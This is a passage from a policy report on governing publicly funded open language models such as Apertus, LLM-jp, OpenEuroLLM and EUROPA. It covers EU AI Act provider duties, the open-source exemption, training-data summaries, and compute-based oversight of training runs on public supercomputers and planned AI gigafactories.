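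LLM-jp looks more like BigScience. By March 2026 it had over 2,600 participants in nine working groups. Researchers from five universities lead seven of the groups, and NII staff lead the other two, including the one on safety. But NII's research centre trains and releases the models with money from the education ministry, so a permanent institution has practical control. NII used that control when it limited access to some versions of the 172-billion-parameter model.

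OpenEuroLLM has the most complicated structure. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, an EU grant record, names Charles University in Prague as coordinator and lists 18 other participants. These include CSC, CINECA, the Barcelona centre and Jülich, which host the four machines on which the project has strategic access. The company AMD Silo AI co-leads the work, according to the project's own account. Neither account covers what happens if the partners disagree about a release.

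EU grants normally leave results with the partners that produce them, so several organisations probably share the rights to Prelude. This could be a problem if the partners had to agree quickly on something new, such as taking down a faulty version. It doesn't affect ordinary users, who already have permission under the Apache licence.

EUROPA probably has the clearest chain of command, since one company, Domyn, leads it. Domyn's earlier models include Colosseum-355B, which is available through NVIDIA's software services, and the company targets regulated fields such as finance and defence, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. The European Commission's announcement of the winner doesn't cover who will own or maintain the model, and a company may well stop updating a free model once it no longer helps the business.

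Maintenance seems safest where a permanent institution is responsible for it, as in Switzerland and Japan. Even there, funding is time-limited. The ETH Board's 20 million Swiss francs for the Swiss AI Initiative cover 2025 to 2028. One of OpenEuroLLM's partners, the Alliance for Language Technologies, could take over from the project. EU member states set it up as a lasting body with its own legal personality. OpenEuroLLM should decide who will maintain the model before the grant ends, while the people who know it are still working on it.

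### Who is the provider under EU law?

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the "provider". The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the provider as the body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission uses a fairly low compute threshold as a guide to which models qualify, and Apertus, Prelude and LLM-jp-4 all exceed it.

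Giving a model away can count as placing it on the market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists uploading a model to a public hub for download as one way of doing so. A Swiss or Japanese university that publishes its weights on Hugging Face, where people in the EU can download them, therefore has duties under EU law.

The Act's exemption for research ends too early to cover universities that publish their models. A consultation paper from the EU AI Office (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping, but only before they reach the market. A team can train a model on LUMI and study it for years without these duties, but the duties begin when the team publishes the weights. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but a model whose licence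 allows any company to use it is unlikely to qualify.

The provider of a model built by a consortium is usually the coordinator, but sometimes the consortium itself, according to LexBlog's report on the Commission's 2025 guidelines. For OpenEuroLLM, this suggests the provider is Charles University, its coordinator. The university could then have to answer for choices made by a company in Finland or a research centre in Germany. The partners can agree to share the cost of a fine, but the Commission would still deal with the university.

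A group like BigScience is a harder case because a consortium with no legal personality can't pay a fine or sign a document. The Commission would have to look for a coordinator. For BLOOM, the obvious candidate is Hugging Face, which coordinated the project and hosts the model, although it could argue that it was only one of many participants. BLOOM came out before the AI Act's duties began in August 2025, so its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. By then, someone will have to publish a summary of the model's training data or argue that it has no provider.

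**Hosting centres.** A centre that only awards computing time isn't the provider, because it doesn't develop the model or publish it under its own name. Nor is a website that hosts the files. CSCS comes closer to being a provider, because its engineers helped to build Apertus and it announces new versions jointly with the two universities. But the official documents for Apertus name the Swiss National AI Institute, so in practice the institute is the provider unless the Commission disagrees. The centres in OpenEuroLLM could share responsibility if the Commission treated the whole consortium as the provider.

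A firm that further trains someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the changes and the new data. For Apertus 70B, a third is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly four times the compute used to train EuroLLM-22B from scratch. The further training for Apertus 1.5 used about an eighth as much compute as the first version, so an outside company could have done the same work without becoming a provider.

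The one-third rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much an adaptation changes a model's behaviour. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so whoever does it would have no duties under this part of the Act. If they built a product on the altered model, they could still have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems.

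### The open-source exemption

The Act reduces the duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they fall into the "systemic risk" category, which covers the most capable models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
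| A representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, reduction of serious risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

For a model to qualify, its provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it. A ban on commercial use or a limit on the number of users disqualifies a model under the guidelines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The restricted versions of LLM-jp's older model would not qualify. Proportionate limits on high-risk uses are acceptable, but some of BLOOM's 13 restrictions may go further.

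To keep the exemption, the provider also can't make money from access to the model. Domyn could sell optional support for EUROPA's model, but it would lose the exemption if it charged companies for a commercial licence. The guidelines may also count it as payment if users must hand over personal data to get the model, unless the provider needs the data only for non-commercial security purposes.

The exemption saves a fully open project less work than it appears to, because such a project publishes most of the technical documentation anyway. The two remaining duties are demanding for a team that trained on trillions of tokens from the web. The team has to know where the text came from and which website owners objected to its use, and publish a summary that outsiders can follow.

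An open licence does not reduce a provider's duties if its model has systemic risk. None of the finished models discussed here that were trained on public supercomputers has reached the compute threshold for this category. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model poses no such risk, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

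Incident reporting would probably be the hardest of these duties for a consortium. It continues after release, so someone has to receive reports, investigate them and warn the authorities, perhaps years after the grant has ended and the researchers have moved to other jobs. A consortium that expects to train a model of that size should name the responsible body in its agreement before training starts and set aside money for the work.

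### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office plans to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers rather than fines, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If those fail, the Commission can request information, examine the model, require the provider to reduce risks, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and require access to its source code. If a model is fully open, the office could download the model and its code without asking the provider.

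Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The €15 million figure is most of what the ETH Board gave the Swiss AI Initiative for four years. Such a fine seems very unlikely for a university project that answers the AI Office's questions, but the possibility is a good reason for a coordinator to know what its partners are doing.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines aren't legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law, so a consortium could challenge a decision about who the model's provider is.

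The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force three days later. It doesn't seem to have changed the duties for open models. Addleshaw Goddard's list of main changes (2026) covers matters such as later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on explicit deepfakes.

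The amendment gives the AI Office sole responsibility for overseeing an AI system when the same provider also makes the general-purpose model it is built on, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). If Domyn is the provider of EUROPA's model and builds a banking assistant on it, Domyn would generally deal with the AI Office for both.

Japan and the United States require much less of these projects. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and give advice but sets no fines, so LLM-jp's obligations at home come mostly from its funding and from voluntary guidelines. The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data if their generative AI is available to people in the state. The safety duties in its SB 53 apply only to models far larger than any public one. Japanese and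 American groups still have to meet the EU duties if they offer their models for download in the EU. NII released LLM-jp-4 in April 2026, after those duties began, and its announcement doesn't mention an EU training-data summary. NII could publish one fairly easily, since it has already documented the data in detail.

### What did Apertus's makers publish?

Apertus came out in September 2025, a month after the AI Act's duties began, so its makers had no grace period. With the model, Hernández-Cano and colleagues published documentation for the Act, an account of how they follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, and a contact address for requests to remove personal data or copyrighted text. The makers hadn't signed the Code by July 2026, when they completed the training-data summary for version 1.5. Providers that haven't signed must show in another way that they comply with the Act, and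 can expect more questions from the AI Office.

Schlag says Apertus satisfies the Act's provisions for base models. This is the team's own assessment, but outsiders have checked one part of it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a method for grading training-data summaries on transparency and usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of them work, has applied it to dozens of models. The lab gave the Swiss AI Initiative's summary for the first Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, the highest grades in its initial research, and called it a role model in *Updates from Providers!* (2026).

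The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the summary for version 1.5 much lower grades, a C and a C+. Nearly all of the drop came from one section, where the makers ticked a box to say that they had used crawlers, programs that collect material from websites, but gave no further details. They downloaded images themselves for this version, which may be why they ticked the box. A photographer can't tell from the summary which sites the crawlers visited. The makers could fix this by adding a page or two of information.

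Even the second summary isn't bad by industry standards. In early August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought about 20 more were missing. It gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) leaves the field for an EU representative blank. The institute doesn't need a representative as long as Apertus counts as open source. But the download page for version 1.5 requires users to share their email address and username, and the European Commission's guidelines treat some collection of personal data as a form of payment. The makers don't appear to earn anything from the addresses, so the Commission probably wouldn't object. If it did object, the institute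 would need a representative in the EU.

### Opt-outs and copies in circulation

Many website owners have recently blocked AI crawlers, but public datasets still contain older copies of their pages. The Apertus team checked which sites had opted out by January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from all its text data going back to 2013, which few developers do. Schlag reports that this reduced the English data by 8% and the rest by 4%.

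Version 1.5 used the same list of opt-outs as the first version, although its data run to April 2026. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in June 2025, its new pages should stay out of the training data, but its articles from 2020 could still be included. The list also doesn't cover every website that appears in the image datasets. The developers could improve this by checking for opt-outs again before each new version, although the first check caused trouble with outside internet providers.

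Requests to delete personal data are more difficult, because the model has already learned from the text. For the first version, the makers planned but did not provide a filter that users could run on the model's output to remove the names of people who had asked for deletion. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, there is still no such filter. Instead, the makers update their training data filters and release new weights at least twice a year, and they urge users to download the new weights.

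This approach is incomplete because version 1.5 started from the weights of version 1, so removing a person's details from the new data doesn't erase what the model learned from the old data. The team did make word-for-word repetition less likely by leaving about one token in 50 out of the training targets. This breaks up long passages, but a name and address can easily fit between two omitted tokens. Training a new model from scratch on the filtered data would solve the problem for that model. The team told ti&m, a Swiss software company, that it planned a completely new model for around the end of 2026.

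None of this affects the copies people already have, and the model has been downloaded millions of times. The makers can't withdraw permission to use those copies because the Apache licence is irrevocable. The acceptable use policy for the first version, as quoted on the Open Source Initiative's forum, also requires users to protect ETH Zurich and EPFL against legal claims arising from their use of the model. But a contributor to the forum pointed out that someone who gets an unmodified copy from another user has to follow only the Apache licence.

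If the makers of Apertus found a serious fault, they could take down the official files, publish a corrected version and, if their privacy policy allows it, email the people who had left an address. They could also ask Amazon, Microsoft, Swisscom and the other companies that offer Apertus to replace it, which would protect many users at once. A recall order from the Commission would mostly lead to the same steps. Someone who runs Apertus on their own computer could still keep using the old version.

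## Do public supercomputers help or hinder oversight based on computing power?

Nobody can recall an open model once people have copies of it, so some researchers want governments to step in earlier, while the developer still needs thousands of chips to train it. This approach, called compute-based oversight, governs AI through the computing power it requires, for example by making developers report very large training runs. Public supercomputers look like an easy place to start because hosting centres already choose who gets the chips and record how many hours each user has them.

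### Why watch the chips?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other things AI developers need, such as data and algorithms. They give four reasons:

- **It is detectable.** A large training run needs thousands of chips, along with a lot of electricity and cooling.
- **It is excludable.** The owner of a chip can refuse to let someone use it. Data and algorithms are harder to keep from people, because anyone who gets a copy can make more.
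- **It is quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and hours, and estimate the number of operations from them.
- **Few companies supply it.** NVIDIA designs most of the leading AI chips, for example, and relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them.

A government can use these properties to see who is training large models, to steer computing power towards projects it favours, or to enforce rules by cutting off access. Public supercomputing programmes already steer computing power, since that is the purpose of an allocation. They have done much less to track large models or enforce rules about them.

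*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to companies that rent out chips. It proposes that these companies check who their customers are, keep records of large jobs, verify what customers tell them and withdraw service from those who break the rules. A provider can do much of this without reading a customer's data. Its billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and the pattern of use helps distinguish a training run from a service that answers users' questions.

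Computing power is only a rough proxy for risk, as the public models show. LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B used about an eighth as much compute as LLM-jp's older 172-billion-parameter model, yet NII found it much better at Japanese conversation. A regulator who looked only at compute would be more concerned about the older model, even though it is weaker.

Another problem, which Ord (2025) raises in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, is that developers can also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, and a threshold for training compute doesn't count that. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply the rules to large developers instead of individual models. That would suit a company with many models and a huge research budget, but it would probably miss a university consortium that trains one large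 model on free machine time.

Pistillo and colleagues (2025) defend thresholds in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, but only as a first filter. They argue that a large run should prompt a closer look, and that other evidence should then be used to judge how risky the model is. This reply is convincing for public supercomputers, where a false alarm does little harm. The centre already knows the team, and few projects come near the thresholds in current law. The filter would still miss a dangerous specialised model that took little compute to train.

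### What does a hosting centre know?

A hosting centre knows more about a project than a typical cloud company does. A cloud customer can rent chips without explaining why, whereas EuroHPC JU reviews every proposal in its AI for Science mode. By January 2026 EuroHPC had awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). Therefore, EuroHPC and its centres together should have an application for each of those projects and a record of the time it used.

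| Information | Does the centre have it? |
|---|---|
| Who is doing the work, and why | Yes, from the application |
| Number of chips and hours | Yes, from its own records |
| Total training compute | Only roughly, unless it also measures speed |
| Computing done on other machines | No, unless the developer reports it |
| Training data | Usually only a description, even if the files are on its disks |
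| What the finished model can do | Only if the developer tests it and shares the results |
| How people use the model after release | No |

A computing centre can only roughly estimate a model's training compute from its GPU-hours. Apertus 70B took about 6 million GPU-hours, and language model training usually runs at 20% to 60% of the chips' peak speed. That puts the total between 4.3 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so CSCS couldn't have told from the hours alone whether Apertus had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25. The developers' own count was 6.7 × 10^24. To narrow the range, a centre would have to measure how hard the chips were working or ask the team for its training logs.

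When a team trains a model in several places, no single centre sees all of the training. Tilde trained TildeOpen on machines in Finland and Germany, and LLM-jp moved its 172-billion-parameter model from one commercial cloud to another partway through training. Under the AI Act, all the compute that goes into a model counts, so only the developer, or someone who collects records from every site, can work out the total.

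The published access rules for EuroHPC, ABCI and INCITE don't appear to require centres to pass any of this to a regulator. The AI Act makes the model's provider responsible for notifying the European Commission. If the provider miscalculates or fails to notify the Commission, the centre may have records that would reveal the problem, but it has no clear duty to check them. EuroHPC's contracts with the centres also have to protect trade secrets, so a centre would probably want a clear legal basis before sending a regulator details of a company's training run.

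### The legal thresholds

Two thresholds matter in Europe and one in the American states that regulate the largest models.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose AI | 10^23 FLOP | A model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model carries systemic risk | Same dates |
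| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar duties | Signed in December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 |

California keeps its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes any university. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower limit was a sensible way to catch specialised biological models, which can be risky at a much smaller size than a chatbot.

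A centre can convert these thresholds into machine time. At the average speed per chip that Apertus reached, 10^23 FLOP takes about 96,000 GPU-hours and 10^25 takes about 9.6 million. EuroHPC's Fast Lane awards at most 50,000 GPU-hours, so at that speed a project with only a Fast Lane award couldn't reach the lower EU threshold by training a model from scratch. EuroHPC could therefore ignore most small awards and look for large runs among a few dozen big ones. It would still need to ask about adapted models, which start with the compute that someone else used to train the original.

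Some public models are closer to 10^25 FLOP than their size suggests. The developers of Apertus 1.5 70B continued training from the first version, which brings its total to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, three-quarters of the threshold. Three more updates of the same size would push it over. AuroraGPT's award for 2026 allows about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% of peak speed, so a slightly more efficient run that used the whole award would also cross the threshold. Argonne would then have duties under EU law if it offered the model in Europe.

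The AI Act's preamble notes that developers of large models must arrange their computing in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the Act's computing threshold. When developers use a public supercomputer, the application and the award provide a written record of that plan.

### Will EUROPA cross the threshold?

EUROPA, the consortium that won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, can use up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. One H100 running for a year at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.25 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP). Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a year would therefore take about 800 H100s, or about 1,070 at 30% of peak speed. For 2.5% to provide that many, EuroHPC would need a total capacity of 32,000 to 43,000 H100-equivalents.

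EuroHPC doesn't appear to publish a total in those units, but one can be estimated. In its January slides, EuroHPC JU counted 30,324 AI chips in service and 27,104 more on the way in JUPITER, Daedalus in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden. All three systems were running by November 2026, when EuroHPC JU listed their places in the world supercomputer rankings. The table converts each type of chip by its peak speed with 16-bit numbers and treats Leonardo's custom chips as ordinary A100s.

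| Machines | Chips | Speed relative to an H100 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Daedalus and Arrhenius | 27,104 | 1.00 | 27,100 |
| MareNostrum 5 | 4,480 | 1.00 | 4,480 |
| Leonardo | 13,824 | 0.32 | 4,360 |
| LUMI | 10,240 | 0.39 | 3,960 |
| Smaller machines | 1,780 | about 0.32 | 580 |
| **Total** | **57,428** | | **about 40,500** |

So 2.5% comes to about 1,010 H100-equivalents. Over a year at 30% of peak speed, that gives:

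1,010 × 990 trillion × 31.5 million seconds × 0.3 = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is just under the threshold, but at 40% it would be 1.3 × 10^25, well over. Whether it crosses the threshold therefore depends on details the announcements don't include.

The estimate depends partly on what EuroHPC means by its capacity. Domyn (2026), which leads EUROPA, describes the award as up to 2.5% of "the entire EuroHPC supercomputing capacity". But EuroHPC usually calculates percentages from its own share of the machine time, which is roughly half on the largest systems. If it does so here, the award is about 500 H100-equivalents, too few to reach 10^25 at either speed.

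If EUROPA lost a third of its computing time, as the Apertus team expected to, even the larger version of the award would give only 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% of peak. But EUROPA could train partly with 8-bit numbers, which JUPITER's chips handle up to twice as fast. EuroHPC's capacity is also growing. MareNostrum 5 now has a section with newer NVIDIA chips, which the January count leaves out, and more AI machines are on order.

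The model's design gives another way to check whether its training would reach 10^25 operations. 葉 (2026) reports in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* that the model will have about 500 billion parameters and come out in 2027. If it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses one parameter in ten for each token, roughly the ratio in LLM-jp's planned large model, it would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach that total. The award could cover most of that training.

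EUROPA will probably finish somewhat below the threshold on public machine time alone, but Domyn also has a large machine of its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt*, describes Colosseum, a supercomputer in southern Italy with 80 NVIDIA GB200 systems of 72 chips each, or 5,760 chips. Its advertised speed of 115 exaflops is 20,000 teraFLOP per second for each chip, which matches NVIDIA's figure for 4-bit numbers with half of them zero. In ordinary 16-bit training, each chip peaks at about 2,500, so the whole machine is equivalent to about 14,500 H100s.

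Even on that lower figure, Colosseum is more than fourteen times as large as EUROPA's share of EuroHPC. At 30% of peak, it could perform 10^25 operations in 27 days. If EUROPA's training used 6.3 × 10^24 operations on the public machines, about ten more days on Colosseum would take the total past the 10^25 threshold. Domyn didn't mention using its own cluster for the model when it announced the award, and it may want to keep the cluster for paying customers. But if Domyn did use Colosseum, neither CINECA nor any other public centre would see that part of the training.

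The EU may therefore be funding an open model that its own law presumes to carry systemic risk. The law allows such models as long as the provider manages the risks. A model just under the threshold, at say 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would be more awkward because the duties wouldn't apply automatically. The Commission could avoid this problem by asking EUROPA to carry out the same tests however much computing power the training uses.

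Domyn's smaller model, Domyn Edge, shows how easily public machines reach the lower threshold. 葉 reports that the company trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo and published it on 20 October. This works out to about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, three times the level at which a model normally counts as general-purpose.

### Who could use a gigafactory?

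The AI gigafactories that EuroHPC is now tendering for would make these thresholds much easier to reach. The table shows how long different machines would take to reach them if a developer could use the entire machine at 30% of its peak speed.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA's share of EuroHPC | about 1,010 | just over a year | over 10 years |
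| Colosseum | about 14,500 | 27 days | 9 months |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 16 days | 5 months |
| Medium gigafactory, phase 1 | 25,000 | 16 days | 5 months |
| Large gigafactory, phase 2 | 100,000 | 4 days | 6 weeks |

The gigafactory times are somewhat optimistic because EuroHPC's official conversion isn't designed to measure training compute. It gives most weight to 8-bit and 4-bit calculations and also counts memory speed. By that measure, one of Colosseum's chips equals 3.44 H100s, but it is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit calculations. A regulator who relied on the official figure could overestimate the compute in a 16-bit training run by about a third.

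Private companies will run these sites and sell most of the computing time, so nobody will review each customer's project as EuroHPC reviews a research proposal. Instead, the tender sets rules on who can be a customer. EuroHPC requires each site to have a "robust screening mechanism" for access requests. If a proposed customer from outside the EU might raise concerns about the EU's security, autonomy or strategic interests, a Public Governance Body must approve the agreement in advance.

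The screening also covers capacity that a site sells through resellers. If an American cloud company leases 10,000 chips in a gigafactory and rents them to its own customers, the rules on screening end users apply to those customers too, regardless of the company's contract with the site. This is one of the tender's more useful ideas for compute-based oversight in general, because a developer who failed the site's check could otherwise go to the reseller.

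It may be hard to apply in practice. The same tender lets large cloud companies keep "operational autonomy" over their part of the machine and exempts the services they sell from the rules that keep data in the EU. The site would need the reseller to tell it who the final customers are and whether they have changed. The site's operating records must stay in the EU under EU jurisdiction, which would help an investigator, but the reseller's customer records might be elsewhere.

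The Public Governance Body's other main job is to approve major changes in a site's ownership, finances or purpose. It must also regularly monitor a site's types of users and how the site screens them. If it finds the screening inadequate, it "may suggest" further measures, which is weak wording for a body meant to protect public security. Its power to refuse certain foreign customers is much stronger.

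These rules protect Europe's security and independence, but mostly don't address the risks of the models that customers train. A screener who follows them would stop a customer linked to a hostile government, but would have no particular reason to question a well-known European company that planned to train a very powerful model without safety tests. The screening and governance rules don't require customers to declare their training compute, test a model for dangerous capabilities or tell the AI Office about a large training run.

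Elsewhere in the tender, model safety appears as a service to customers. Bidders can earn points for offering safety filters, compliance tools and ways to audit a system against the AI Act, but customers don't have to use them. The sites have to comply with the Act, although its main duties for a new model would normally fall on the customer who releases it.

Screening also carries little weight in choosing the winners. It is one of seven points that evaluators consider under security and quality of service, a heading worth 15 of the 100 technical points. The technical score makes up 40% of the first stage, which counts for half of the final result, so the whole heading is worth at most 3% of a bidder's total, but a bid that scores below 9 out of 15 on it fails.

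A small change would make the system useful for overseeing model risk. The Public Governance Body already has to monitor users, so each site could also give it and the AI Office a confidential list of customers whose planned runs exceed 10^25 FLOP. Adding this now would be awkward for EuroHPC because bids for large sites are due on 30 December, but it could include the change in the further contracts it will sign for the second phase.

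The publicly bought share of the machine also needs attention. In an FAQ written before the tender, EuroHPC JU left each member state to manage and allocate its own capacity. Eighteen states are buying time alongside EuroHPC, so a consortium could combine several awards into one large run, and no government would know the total unless governments compared their records.

### How much of the world's AI computing is public?

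Even perfect oversight of public supercomputers would miss nearly all of the largest training runs. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. Companies' share of the machines' total computing power rose from 40% to 80% over that period. The true public share is probably much lower than the remaining 20%, because the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI chips and governments publish details of their machines more readily than companies do.

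All of EuroHPC's machines together have an estimated 40,500 H100-equivalents of computing power. That is about a fifth of what xAI's Colossus would have had in 2025 if its 200,000 chips were all H100s. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so EuroHPC's share would be under 0.3%.

The gigafactories would add at least 220,000 H100-equivalents in their first phase and bring the total to at least 600,000 in their second. But by 2028, when the first sites should open, companies elsewhere will have added far more.

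In *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, Marchandon reports that Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, is more optimistic. Sharka argues that Europe already has the computing power it needs, because training a frontier model takes much less than serving hundreds of millions of users. The biggest companies do use many of their chips to serve customers. But they also run a great many experiments before each final training run, and a one-year award of about 1,000 H100-equivalents leaves little room for those.

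Public supercomputers provide only a small share of computing power, so regulators can learn to check large training runs on them with little risk that a mistake will let a uniquely dangerous model through. The small share also means that a reporting rule limited to publicly funded developers could backfire. Companies could avoid it by renting private chips, and the burden would fall mainly on universities.

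### What happens to oversight after release?

Oversight through computing power works best while one organisation controls both the chips and the model. A company that releases a closed model keeps some of this control, because it runs the model itself and can see how people use it. The hosting centre's involvement with an open model ends at release, when people no longer need the supercomputer to use the model.

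Sharka told Reuters that the EUROPA model would be reproducible as well as open, and that companies and governments could run it on their own equipment at no cost. At 16 bits per parameter, its 500 billion parameters would take up about 1,000 GB. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, enough to hold the model. Discoverer, a small EuroHPC machine in Bulgaria, has four such servers, and anyone with a modest budget can rent one from a cloud company. If the weights were compressed, the model could run on a smaller server.

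A customer renting one server would fall below any threshold designed to catch large training runs. Heim and colleagues' proposals could still help against a criminal who used thousands of chips to run an open model at scale, because the provider's records would show it, but they would do nothing about a small group asking the model for help with a pathogen.

The strongest reason to think that public supercomputers hinder oversight is that they help create models that are beyond the reach of compute-based rules as soon as they succeed. The marginal risk has been small so far, but this would become a serious objection if EUROPA outperformed the best existing systems.

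### Public machines as a testing ground

Public supercomputers could still help test how well an outsider can check the computing power a developer reports, which also matters for much larger clusters. A trial could cover every award large enough to pass 10^23 FLOP. The developer would estimate the total before training and report it afterwards, and the centre would make its own estimate from its logs. The AI Office could then check how often the developer's and the centre's figures agreed within the 30% margin of error that the Commission's guidelines allow.

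Apertus shows that estimates of computing power can match closely when a team publishes its figures. The simple formula and the developers' detailed count differ by about 7%, and the developers' speed measurements fit the GPU-hours they reported. Many university teams publish the figures needed for this kind of comparison, whereas few companies would let a regulator publish one.

Testing with honest researchers is too easy, however, because regulators mainly need to catch developers who split a run between several accounts or disguise it as something else. A centre could study this by asking one team to hide a small training run among ordinary physics simulations and another to find it from power use and network traffic. Large public machines suit this exercise unusually well because they run so many kinds of work side by side. Commercial AI clusters run less varied work, so the results wouldn't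 transfer perfectly.

A trial would also need someone independent to judge it. EuroHPC's job is to build up European computing and promote its use, and the European Commission sits on its board. The Commission also chose EUROPA, and its AI Office would enforce the AI Act against the same project. When the Commission announced the winner, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said that the model would show Europe "can match the best". An official who later had to delay the model's release would be setting back a project the Commission itself had chosen and promoted.

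The hosting centres have a similar conflict of interest. CSCS helped to build Apertus, and four of the centres that host EuroHPC machines are partners in OpenEuroLLM. These centres know the training runs better than anyone, but they also want the models to succeed.

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power, which its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split the agency up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion first. Europe could reduce the conflict over EUROPA without creating a new agency, because the AI Office can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It could name them before training finishes, give them the centres' logs as well as the model, and publish their main findings before the weights are released.
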